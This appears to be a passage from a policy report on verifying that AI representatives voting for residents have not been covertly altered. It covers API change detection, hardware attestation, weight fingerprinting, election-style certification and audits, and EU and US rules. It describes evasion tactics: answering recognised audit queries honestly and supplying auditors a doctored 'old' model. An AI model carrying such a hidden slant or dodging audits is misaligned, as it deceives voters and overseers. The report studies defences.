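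Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned those probabilities. Their method looks for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these prompts sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie.

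The method asks five such prompts three times each. If an unchanged model splits evenly between two tokens, its three answers to one prompt will all agree 25% of the time. They will agree on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time, so this result is strong evidence of a change. The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

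*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence over many checks, much as the betting test from Richter and colleagues does. In controlled trials, it detected a new version or a compressed model at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. In November 2025, it tracked the same Kimi K2 model as served by several companies. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's service set off an alarm, while the service from Moonshot, the model's developer, set off none. A DeepInfra customer could have learned that the service was unstable, but would have had trouble spotting a new change.

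### Three questions with very different costs

A town can use these monitors to learn whether anything has changed, but it also needs to know whether votes on an issue have changed and whether somebody intended the change.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything change? | A few short prompts on any subject, repeated every hour | $0.14 to $2.20 a year |
| Did votes on housing change by half a point? | Thousands of residents' notes, put to both versions | $345 per update |
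| Did somebody intend the change? | The company's logs, training data and staff | More queries won't answer it |

A general test takes little effort because almost any retraining also changes a model's answers on unrelated topics. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess which issue a beneficiary cares about.

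But a legitimate update would set off the same alarm. If a provider updates its model twice a month and hides a covert shift in one update every five years, only one alarm in 120 will involve the shift. The provider may also have announced that update for an ordinary reason, such as Marta's shorter explanations, in which case nobody would be surprised by the alarm.

An alarm is more significant when the provider has not announced a change. The auditor can also use an alarm to decide when to pay for the paired housing test. The lack of an alarm does not rule out a change, because a rule that sent only housing questions to a different model would not affect the answer to "x".

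It is also not always obvious what counts as a change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing a model from cases where behaviour varies although the provider considers the model the same. A contract that promised Joan's town "the same model" might not cover those cases, so it would be better for the contract to list the layers that must stay fixed.

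Outside tests can't establish the intent behind a change. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the company Parasail, which explained that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked other companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

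Even strong evidence that a model is falsely labeled does not establish the motive. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and eleven failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers say that such a mismatch does not prove which model was running or what the seller intended, and that a service that passes once may not pass later.

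### What weakens these tests

Auditors have no independent reference copy of most leading models. An auditor can catch a dishonest reseller by comparing its answers with those of the official service, but if the developer introduced the covert shift, the official service would contain it too. The auditor could then compare new answers only with those saved before the update. Published weights partly solve this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but that copy could also contain a secret loyalty.

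Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 highest probabilities for each token and Anthropic returned none, according to Cai and colleagues. That September, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive there.

Different users may also get different versions. If a provider tries an update on 5% of accounts first, an auditor with one account will probably miss it, while an auditor with 45 accounts would have a 90% chance of having at least one with the update. Regional versions cause the same difficulty. Joan's representative also has its own memory and the operator's system prompt, and the auditor doesn't test either by sending "x" straight to the model.

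### What access would help

Fixed version names would let an operator choose when to update and give an auditor something definite to compare. But a name alone is not enough. After Together AI's redirect, for example, a customer could have kept requesting the old model without noticing the change. The provider should also have to announce when a name starts to point to a different model, and it should keep the old version running so that an auditor can follow up an alarm with the paired housing test.

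Regular monitoring would be cheaper if the provider returned probabilities. The monitoring need not reveal much about the town's residents, since the test prompt can be a single letter. A dated list of updates would help explain alarms, including those caused by new hardware.

Some queries should come from ordinary accounts, because Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise audit questions and answer only those with the promised model. The town could set up a few dozen test residents with invented notes that never change, and have their representatives answer questions through the same service as Joan's. Each test resident's later answers would be compared with that resident's earlier ones, so differences between residents would not affect the result. The town would have to keep the list of test residents secret from both the provider and the operator.

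## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of which model is running

Statistical tests can only suggest that a model has changed. Some servers can prove which software they are running with an attestation, a statement signed by the server's hardware. Apple has used attestations since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple built PCC so that people could check that nobody, including Apple, could keep or read their requests. With some additions, the same tools could show Joan's town which model cast its votes.

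### Fingerprints, signatures and public logs

A hash is a short value computed from a file and used to identify it, like the checksums Marta's company saves. Suppose a toy model has four weights: 12, 47, 80 and 35. Its hash function combines two numbers a and b by computing 3a + 7b and keeping the last two digits. The first two weights give 365, so their hash is 65. The other two give 485, so their hash is 85. Combining 65 and 85 gives 790, so the root hash of the whole file is 90. Now somebody changes the second weight from 47 to 48.

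| File | Hash of first pair | Hash of second pair | Root hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 47, 80, 35 | 65 | 85 | 90 |
| 12, 48, 80, 35 | 72 | 85 | 11 |

This structure is called a hash tree or Merkle tree. Someone who trusts the root hash of 90 can check the 47 using only its neighbour, 12, and the other pair's hash, 85. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since many other files also produce 90. SHA-256, a common hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result.

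The provider signs the file by combining the root hash with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature for 90 is not valid for 11, so an intruder who alters a weight cannot reuse it. But the provider can sign 11 as well, then show one signed version to an auditor and the other to Joan.

A transparency log prevents that if everyone accepts only the versions listed in it. The log is a public record that the operator can add to but cannot delete from without being noticed. It is usually a hash tree too, with entries in place of weights. Each new entry changes the root, but the operator can prove that the new tree still contains all of the old one. If the operator showed people different lists, they would discover it by comparing roots.

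### One request through Apple's servers

Suppose Joan asks her iPhone to summarise the housing measure. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that the devices send requests for summaries to PCC but proofread text locally (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026).

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, long before Joan makes her request, the company signs the software for its servers and enters measurements (hashes) of all the code in a transparency log. When a server starts, its security hardware lets it run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more code while it is running.

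Joan's phone then needs permission to use the service. Apple checks that the phone is eligible and gives it a token, which the phone exchanges for a batch of single-use tokens. Apple signs these without seeing what is on them, so it cannot later connect one to Joan. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) compares this to buying coins at an arcade, where using a coin in a machine doesn't reveal who bought it. To hide the phone's internet address, a separate company relays the request.

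Before sending anything private, the phone gets attestations from several servers. Each attestation contains measurements of the server's software and a public encryption key. The phone checks that the hardware is genuine and that the measurements match a release in the log. It then encrypts Joan's text so that only servers that pass both checks can read it, and sends nothing to the others. The server that handles the request writes the summary and deletes her text.

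The anonymity would also make it harder for a dishonest provider of AI representatives to answer an auditor's questions with an honest model and Joan's with another, because the provider wouldn't know who was asking. Apple also designed the routing so that nobody can steer a request to a particular server based on its content. The software on the server still has to read the request, so it could treat housing questions differently, but the rule for doing so would be in the code that Apple had logged.

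The system did not work exactly as documented. Dittmar and colleagues could use a "one-time" token between two and five times, and the servers accepted a longer-lived token whose signature they had blanked out. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature, but it did not seem to be switched on. These faults did not let anyone in without a valid one-time token, but they show that reading published source code is not enough to know how a server behaves.

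### Are the weights covered?

For a voter, the weights matter more than the code, and Apple's announcements don't make clear whether the phone checks the weights. Apple says that "all code and model assets" have the same protection against tampering, which should stop an intruder from altering the weights on a server. But its promises about the log and the attestations mention only code. The phone's request names a model, but the same name can later refer to different weights.

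The table of contents of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, lists settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour while it runs. If a model or its system prompt could arrive that way, nobody could tell from the logged code alone which model answered Joan.

Outsiders can inspect much of the software around the model. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple gives them the compiled software for each release, the source code for some key components, and tools for running a PCC server on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. However, the models that researchers can run on the Mac are "demonstration models". The builds are also not reproducible, meaning that researchers cannot compile the source code and get exactly the software that Apple ships.

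Dittmar and colleagues therefore fell back on a behavioural test. They had put thousands of benchmark questions to PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026. To check whether the model had stayed the same, they repeated some of the questions and got the same results, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. If the attestation had given them an easy way to identify the weights, they would probably have used it.

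Apple can also wait up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its software. That delay is reasonable for a privacy system under constant study, but AI representatives could finish voting on a town's decision before anyone had examined the software they ran on.

### The system in late 2026

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips, and began using models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company's devices will still trust only software that it has approved. Apple keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware involved. Attestation of components that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent manufacturers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) states that the software that runs the host machines is open source.

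Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google's servers during a summer preview and to publish a research programme and more documentation later in the year. Its security guide now covers AI agents that use tools and hold longer conversations, which brings PCC closer to the work of an AI representative.

According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an outside researcher named Drinor used Apple's research tools to find a serious flaw that undermined PCC's privacy and security guarantees, and Apple paid Drinor $150,000. Someone without those tools might never have found it.

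### A service that fingerprints the weights

An ordinary attestation describes the software present when a server starts, but the server loads the model's weights from disk afterwards, so the attestation doesn't cover them. Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses, extends the attestation to the weights (Tinfoil, 2026). It splits them into blocks of about 4,000 bytes, builds a hash tree from the blocks and puts the root hash in the server's startup instructions, which the attestation covers. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root hash, and the read fails if a single bit differs.

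The overhead is small. Each block of 4,096 bytes needs a 32-byte hash, so the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files. Preparing Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model takes about 80% longer on a fast disk, but the model runs at full speed once it is in the chips' memory. The disk checks can't protect it there, so the hardware has to keep intruders out of the memory.

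Anyone can download a public model's weights, calculate the root hash and compare it with the attestation. Customers can't do this for a private model, but they can check whether its root hash changes from day to day. These are Tinfoil's own claims, though it has published the fingerprinting tool's code, so others can test that part.

### Signing a model before release

Model signing is simpler and needs no special hardware. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a common format and free software for it. The software hashes each file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Google (2025) announced the first stable version and recommends using it with Sigstore. Sigstore is a service that ties each signature to a developer's or system's login identity and records it in a transparency log. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*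 (2025) traces this approach to the logs that protect website certificates, which website owners can search for certificates wrongly issued in their name.

A valid signature proves that a particular person or system signed the files and that the files have not changed since. According to Google's announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore*, this guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

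A signature also protects the files only until someone checks it. Tinfoil points out that a dishonest host could change the disk afterwards. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack the security company developed that swaps a model's weights as the server loads them. Signing therefore works better for a town that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines than for one that relies on a provider's servers.

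### A receipt for every vote

Nobody appears to have combined these parts for AI representatives. In one possible design, each vote would come with a receipt containing the fingerprints of the weights and system prompt that produced it. The server's hardware would sign the receipt together with a hash of the vote, so that nobody could attach one model's receipt to another model's vote. With the toy fingerprints, the town's 9,000 receipts might look like this.

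| Number of votes | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8,955 | 90 | 41 |
| 45 | 11 | 41 |

Anyone could see that 45 residents, or 0.5%, had a different model from everyone else. A receipt could also include fingerprints of the routing rule and the tools. That would expose a provider that sent housing questions to a special model, which the cheap outside tests would miss.

In July 2025, Grok's published prompts were missing a line. A fingerprint of the system prompt in use would have exposed the mismatch, because anyone could have hashed the published version and compared the two. The fingerprint would have to leave out text that changes for each user, such as the date or Joan's notes.

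Joan's notes need separate protection. Google plans to give its private AI servers a long-term memory, encrypted with keys that only users' devices hold (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). A similar design would make it hard for a provider's staff to rewrite what she had said about the gardens. But the provider's software would still write the notes, so an update could distort new ones.

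Receipts must also not reveal how anyone voted. Blind signatures like Apple's could let Joan's representative prove that it acted for an eligible resident without identifying her.

A receipt shows which model ran, but not whether that model represented the person faithfully. If the provider's leaders approved, signed and logged the altered weights for everyone, all 9,000 receipts would show 11 and match the log. Only an audit or a comparison of votes could reveal the slant.

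Even then, the receipts would make the comparison more reliable. A provider that wanted to hide a shift could give the auditor a doctored "old" model that already leaned towards building, so that the two versions seemed to agree. If the town had June's receipts, the auditor could check that the old copy's fingerprint was 90 before testing it.

### Proving how a model was trained

A fingerprint identifies the finished weights but doesn't show how the provider made them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes checking this by repeating some of the training. The provider saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier reruns a few of the stretches between them to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. Because of small numerical differences between chips, the results never match exactly, so the verifier has to allow some error, which a dishonest provider might exploit.

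Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test based on memorization. A model tends to be unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. If a provider claims to have used certain data at a certain point in training, the nearby checkpoint should therefore predict that data unusually well. They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It seems better at exposing data that the provider falsely claims to have used than at finding a few hundred secret examples, unless the verifier happens to rerun the part of training that used them.

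With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can convince a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly while keeping the inputs secret, so the verifier doesn't need to rerun the model or see its weights. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) did this for language models in *zkLLM*. They could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The verifier would not have to trust the server's hardware, because the proof depends on mathematics.

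Proving all 9,000 votes at 15 minutes each would take one machine about 94 days. The town could instead make the provider commit to a fingerprint for every vote, then require proofs for 300 votes chosen at random, which would take about three days. If 1% of the votes came from another model, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports a proving time of about 15 minutes for each 16-example training step of an image model with 10 million weights. Training that model on 20,000 examples, the number in Marta's update, would take 1,250 steps and about 13 days of proving. Leading language models are thousands of times larger. Both results date from 2024, so newer methods are probably faster, but proofs of training would have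 to improve enormously to cover a modern model.

Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the provider used the data it declared, and that data could still be slanted.

### Hardware flaws and trust in the manufacturer

Attestations take much less computation than cryptographic proofs, but they can be trusted only if the hardware that signs them is secure. In 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that recovered attestation keys from Intel server chips using less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machine. Anyone with such a key could sign false attestations. Cloud customers have reason to worry about physical access, especially when the suspected attacker is the provider, which owns the building.

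Apple tries to make physical attacks expensive and easy to discover. It takes detailed images of server parts during manufacture, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive. These measures protect well against spies and dishonest staff, but much less well against Apple itself. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls the original design's guarantees questionable because the operator and the root of trust, the component on which every other check depends, are essentially the same party. Mortensen adds that outsiders have to trust how Apple created and handled the servers' keys.

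Spreading trust over several companies is a partial solution. On Google's servers, Apple's attestations of the most sensitive components rely on two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest manufacturer should not be enough to fake one. A town could also require its provider to run the model in another company's data centre. The manufacturers would still have great power, though. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter's warning that a chip maker holds the keys and could share access with others, willingly or under compulsion. A government with an interest in the vote might be able to compel a chip maker to do this.

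### Trade secrets

Fingerprints and attested hardware don't require providers to show every town their weights, which providers can fairly say are worth billions. A fingerprint is a hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it. In the attested hardware design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the weights stay encrypted until a server has proved what it is running, and even the company that hosts the server can't read them.

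The same hardware could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. Tinfoil is working with Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, on a system where the auditor supplies the questions and the provider the weights. The test runs inside protected hardware, and the auditor receives only the results. The paired housing test could run this way, since the auditor needs only the answers of both versions. Looking for a hidden objective is harder, because the provider would have to agree in advance to let the auditor's tools examine the model's internal activity.

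### Few people check

Most people will never read a transparency log, and few experts have the time. Dittmar and colleagues describe themselves as the first to reverse-engineer PCC on mobile devices, more than a year after its release. The security company NCC Group needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's similar system, and still noted several limits in its coverage of some components.

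According to a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, Trail of Bits audited a related system at WhatsApp and reported eight high-severity problems, all of them ways to pass attestation with incomplete measurements. A beneficiary of covert influence would look for incomplete measurements because they leave room to change something that no fingerprint covers.

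A log does make a small number of experts more useful. If everyone receives the same logged version, one person can find a fault on everyone's behalf, and the phones do the routine comparison automatically. But Apple's phones accept any release that Apple has approved and logged, even if nobody else has examined it. Mortensen stresses that publishing software doesn't by itself make it trustworthy.

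Joan's town could set a stricter rule by having its vote-counting software reject any vote whose receipt did not match a model version that the town's own auditor had tested and approved. Residents would then not need to check anything. The provider could still update its model at any time, but the new version could not vote until the auditor had approved it. If the provider found a dangerous fault in the approved version the night before a vote, the town would have to postpone it or ask residents to vote themselves.

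## Voting-machine certification and what AI law asks when a model changes

American voting machines are already subject to a similar rule. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Congress created in 2002, certifies a specific version of a voting system after an accredited laboratory tests it against federal guidelines. Manufacturers take part voluntarily, but most states now require certification, as Stella reports in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (2026).

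### Small fixes and larger changes

Under the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, a manufacturer needs the commission's approval before it changes a certified system, even to correct the documentation. The procedure depends on whether the change is minor. A minor change does not alter the counting code or affect accuracy, and a laboratory can review it in less than about 100 hours. A change is not minor if it has "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect the system's performance and compliance, no matter how few lines it alters.

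Suppose a manufacturer wants to correct a misspelt word on the screen of its ballot scanner. It tells a laboratory what it wants to change and why the change should count as minor. The laboratory decides for itself. If it agrees, it sends the EAC its written reasons and hashes of the new software. The EAC can still overrule them both.

Changing how the scanner reads faint pencil marks would be a modification. The laboratory would test the changed part, any other part the change could affect, and the whole system. The modified system would get a new version number and a new certificate. A manufacturer that sends out an unapproved change can lose its certificate and its right to submit other systems.

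The manual makes an exception for emergencies. If a system can't run an election without a change, the manufacturer and the state's chief election official can ask to use it before testing is complete. They must ask at least five days before the election, and a laboratory must already have done as much of the testing as it can. The full tests take place after the election.

### Who builds the software and who checks the copies

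The laboratory, rather than the manufacturer, produces the final program. Its staff erase a computer, install the tools that turn source code into a working program, and record a hash of the resulting setup. They then compile the source code they have reviewed and hash the finished program. The EAC calls this a trusted build. The laboratory deposits the source code, program, instructions and hashes in an EAC repository. When the manufacturer later modifies the system, the laboratory can retrieve the original stored tools, check their hash and add only the changed files.

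Local officials can then check their own machines. The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* describes how the laboratory's hashes pass through the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and the state to each county, where officials compare them with hashes from their equipment. The EAC also inspects installed systems if the local authority agrees. In September 2025, its staff spent two days comparing the system in Cochise County, Arizona, with the certified version, according to the EAC's *Hash Verification Project Report* (2026).

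The manufacturer supplies the tools for these checks, which is their weak point. According to documents that WhoWhatWhy obtained, the EAC investigated the manufacturer ES&S about 40 days before the 2020 election. The question was whether the way ES&S installed and validated software had left touch-screen systems in up to 19 states open to unapproved code, a problem that examiners in Texas had raised. Machines from a newer manufacturer, VotingWorks, display a signed code that anyone can scan. But VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* shows that the check relies on the company's own website and root certificate, so an official who suspected VotingWorks would want another way to check.

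### Auditing the paper instead of the software

Even perfect hash checks would miss a fault in the certified version. A risk-limiting audit avoids this problem by checking the election result against paper ballots. It limits the chance that officials will confirm a wrong result to a known maximum.

Suppose Joan's town votes on the flats with 9,000 hand-marked ballots, and the scanner reports 5,400 for yes and 3,600 for no. Officials draw ballots at random from the whole pile and read them by eye. As in the test by Richter and colleagues, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each yes ballot multiplies the money by 1.2 and each no ballot by 0.8, which is twice the share of the vote the scanner reported for that side. If the money reaches 10 units, the officials accept the result. Until then they keep drawing, and if it never reaches 10, they end up counting every ballot by hand.

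| Ballots read | Yes | No | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 120 | 72 | 48 | 11.2 |

If the town had really split evenly, each ballot would be as likely to cut the money by 20% as to raise it by 20%. The average would stay at one unit, so the money would reach 10 at most one time in ten, and even less often if "no" had won. The officials therefore have at most a 10% chance of accepting a wrong result, whether a bug, an intruder or the manufacturer caused the error. Appel and Stark (2020) call this property software independence.

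Audits take more work when the margin is narrower. According to doc.surf's *Risk-limiting audit*, officials need to read about 700 of 64,000 ballots when the margin is 8 points, or only about 80 if they can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. Without that comparison, a one-point margin would require reading about 46,000. Pairing also saves work, for the same reason, when an auditor puts the same questions to two versions of a model.

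All these audits need ballots that voters marked themselves, a list of where every ballot is, and secure storage, according to Verified Voting's *Differences Between RLA Methods* (2020). Few places use these audits widely. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023) found no jurisdiction that required one for every contest. Georgia law required an audit of one contest every two years, and Colorado law required audits of two contests per election.

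### What would work for AI representatives

A town could adopt the EAC's approval procedure with few changes. The provider would file a description of each model update, an outside laboratory would decide how much to test, and the town would accept votes only from versions with an approved hash. Storing each approved version outside the company would also help, because paired tests need the old version. The manual's reporting rules are also useful because they require manufacturers to report every malfunction within 15 business days, and the EAC passes credible reports from election officials to other places with similar systems. But the EAC doesn't accept anonymous reports, and this would deter an employee of the provider who had found a covert shift.

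The distinction between minor changes and modifications is harder to apply to language models. A voting machine keeps its counting code in identifiable files, so a laboratory can see whether a change touches it. A language model has no separate part for housing votes, and even a prompt edit about answer length can affect its performance elsewhere. A better rule would count an update as minor if paired tests found no shift above a set size on the issues coming to a vote. Testing for a half-point shift costs $345 per issue, so a provider could afford to test most updates.

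The trusted build is only partly applicable to AI models. Retraining a large model takes far more computing than recompiling code with the same tools, and the result would differ slightly each time. A laboratory could more easily repeat a small update by fine-tuning the last approved weights on Marta's 20,000 examples. It could then compare its copy's votes with those of the company's version. If the two disagreed on housing by more than repeated runs normally do, the company might have used something it hadn't declared. This check would not catch a slant in the 20,000 examples.

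Fully retesting a model after every update would take much too long. According to Stella, VotingWorks waited nearly two years for the certificate it received in September 2026, while OpenAI changed one of its default models twice in March 2026. The simplest solution is to use a fixed version for votes and let the provider update its other services freely. Joan's representative would then be a little out of date, which matters less if the town supplies the text of each measure.

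The emergency exception would be riskier for AI representatives than for voting machines. A provider could describe a covert shift as an urgent repair, and the laboratory might not have time to test for it before Joan's vote counted. An election official does have to support the request, which offers some protection.

### Making a record of what people wanted

The greatest difficulty is that AI representatives leave nothing equivalent to a marked ballot. A printed copy of Joan's vote would not help, because the software under suspicion would have produced it. Her stored notes are not independent either, since the model chose the questions and wrote the notes.

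The town could create the missing record by asking randomly chosen residents to mark paper ballots before their representatives vote. If the representatives then voted 60% to 40% for the flats, about 115 of these ballots would usually be enough to confirm, at the same 10% risk, that most residents wanted the flats. Nobody would have to trust the model, the provider or the notes. This is cheaper and easier to explain than most other ways of checking AI representatives.

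The method has some practical problems. Any ballot in a box can be checked, but residents can ignore a letter, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Residents who have never thought about the measure may answer almost at random. The method also suits delegates better than trustees, because a trustee may have good reasons to vote against what a person says they want.

The required sample grows quickly as the margin narrows. With a one-point margin, 46,000 residents would have to mark ballots, which would remove much of the reason for having representatives. Comparing each resident's ballot with their own representative's vote would reduce the number. But if honest representatives got 5% of votes wrong, detecting a half-point shift would still take about 17,250 people, and officials would have to link ballots to names or codes. A town might therefore decide to hold a direct vote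 whenever the margin is below two or three points.

### European rules for model providers

No law specifically covers updates to AI representatives, but several general rules apply to the companies that provide their models. The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), these providers must prepare technical documentation for companies that build on their models and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. They must also publish a summary of their training content.

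The Act requires providers to keep the model's technical documentation up to date. An annex lists the required contents, including what the model is designed to optimise for and how the provider tested it and checked its data for biases. Marta's update should therefore appear in the documentation, but her company would not have to measure the update's effect on housing votes. The AI Office would receive the documentation on request, but Joan would have no right to see it.

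A company that deliberately introduced a covert shift would have to either document it or give regulators an incomplete file and risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The fine is a real deterrent if someone later reveals the truth, but it does little to help uncover the shift. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement begins in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

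The Act presumes that the most capable models pose "systemic risk", so their providers must also assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation of large populations. A covert shift in how models advise a million voters could fit that description. A shift in how representatives vote fits less clearly, since a model that votes for Joan doesn't have to persuade her of anything, so a company could carry out the assessment in good faith without testing how its model votes.

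The code also requires cybersecurity for the models and reports of serious incidents within two to fifteen days, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These measures are better suited to dealing with an intruder than with a chief executive who ordered the change to the model.

Another part of the Act, which may matter more to Joan, classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. An AI representative that advised her on a referendum would probably qualify, and one that voted for her would affect the result more directly. The company offering such a system would have to keep automatic logs and reassess the system after a substantial modification, but it would do the reassessment itself, without the outside laboratory that the EAC requires. The Act originally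 set these duties to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so a town shouldn't rely on them yet.

### California's SB 53 and federal purchasing

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before releasing "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of one, according to the California Legislature. The report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other details, as ZwillGen explains. An update that made explanations shorter might not count as a substantial modification. Even if it did, the company could accurately describe the model's intended uses without mentioning housing.

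According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the stricter parts of the law deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A covert shift on flats would fall far below this threshold. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, as Wilson Sonsini notes, but the statute makes an intruder's modification a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The law's whistleblower protections also centre on catastrophic risks and breaches of the law itself, so an employee who reported a political slant might not be protected.

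SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its published safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, according to DLA Piper (2025). A similar rule would suit AI representatives' model specs and system prompts, but with notice before the change, so that residents have time to object. The rule would also need to define a material modification, which DLA Piper notes SB 53 does not do.

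The US government's purchasing rules come closest to forbidding a covert shift. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to favour one side on housing would probably break this rule.

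However, the order applies only to models that federal agencies buy, so it would not cover a contract with Joan's town. It lets a vendor show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, without revealing the weights. Those documents would go to the agency, which need not publish them, and they might not show a shift in the weights. The order also does not prescribe a test for slant on a single issue.

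### Government access before release

In June 2026, another executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order imposes no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. If the town's representatives had run on one of the withdrawn models, they could not have voted for almost three weeks.

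Early access could help officials catch a company's covert shift, since they could compare versions before anyone used the new one. But The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Residents therefore have no good way to find out whether the framework covers routine updates, or whether officials test for political slant or ask for changes.

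| Rule | Must the provider test for a small shift on housing? | Must it record the update? | Who would be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | No | Yes, in its technical documentation | The AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Only if its assessment of systemic risk covers such shifts | Yes | The AI Office |
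| SB 53 | No | Only if the update is substantial, and in general terms | The public |
| Federal purchasing order | The order sets no such test | It depends on the contract | The agency that buys the model |
| US access before release | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | The federal government |

### When a government controls the approvals

Any organization that can block a covert shift in a model can also block an honest update, and a government that controlled the organization could use this power to influence how people's AI representatives vote without writing any code. If a company submitted several versions, officials could approve the one that favored their views and call it the most neutral.

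The EAC's recent history gives real grounds for this worry. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to revise its voting-machine guidelines and rescind earlier certifications. The League of Women Voters argued that the order to rescind certifications had no lawful basis, because the EAC may decertify a system only if the system fails the guidelines that applied to it, someone changed it without approval, or the manufacturer broke the procedures in a way that casts doubt on the system.

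By July 9, 2026, the commission had no members. One had resigned in April, and the White House dismissed two by email and let the last resign, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). The White House said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections. It cited *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June Supreme Court decision on the president's power to remove members of another independent agency.

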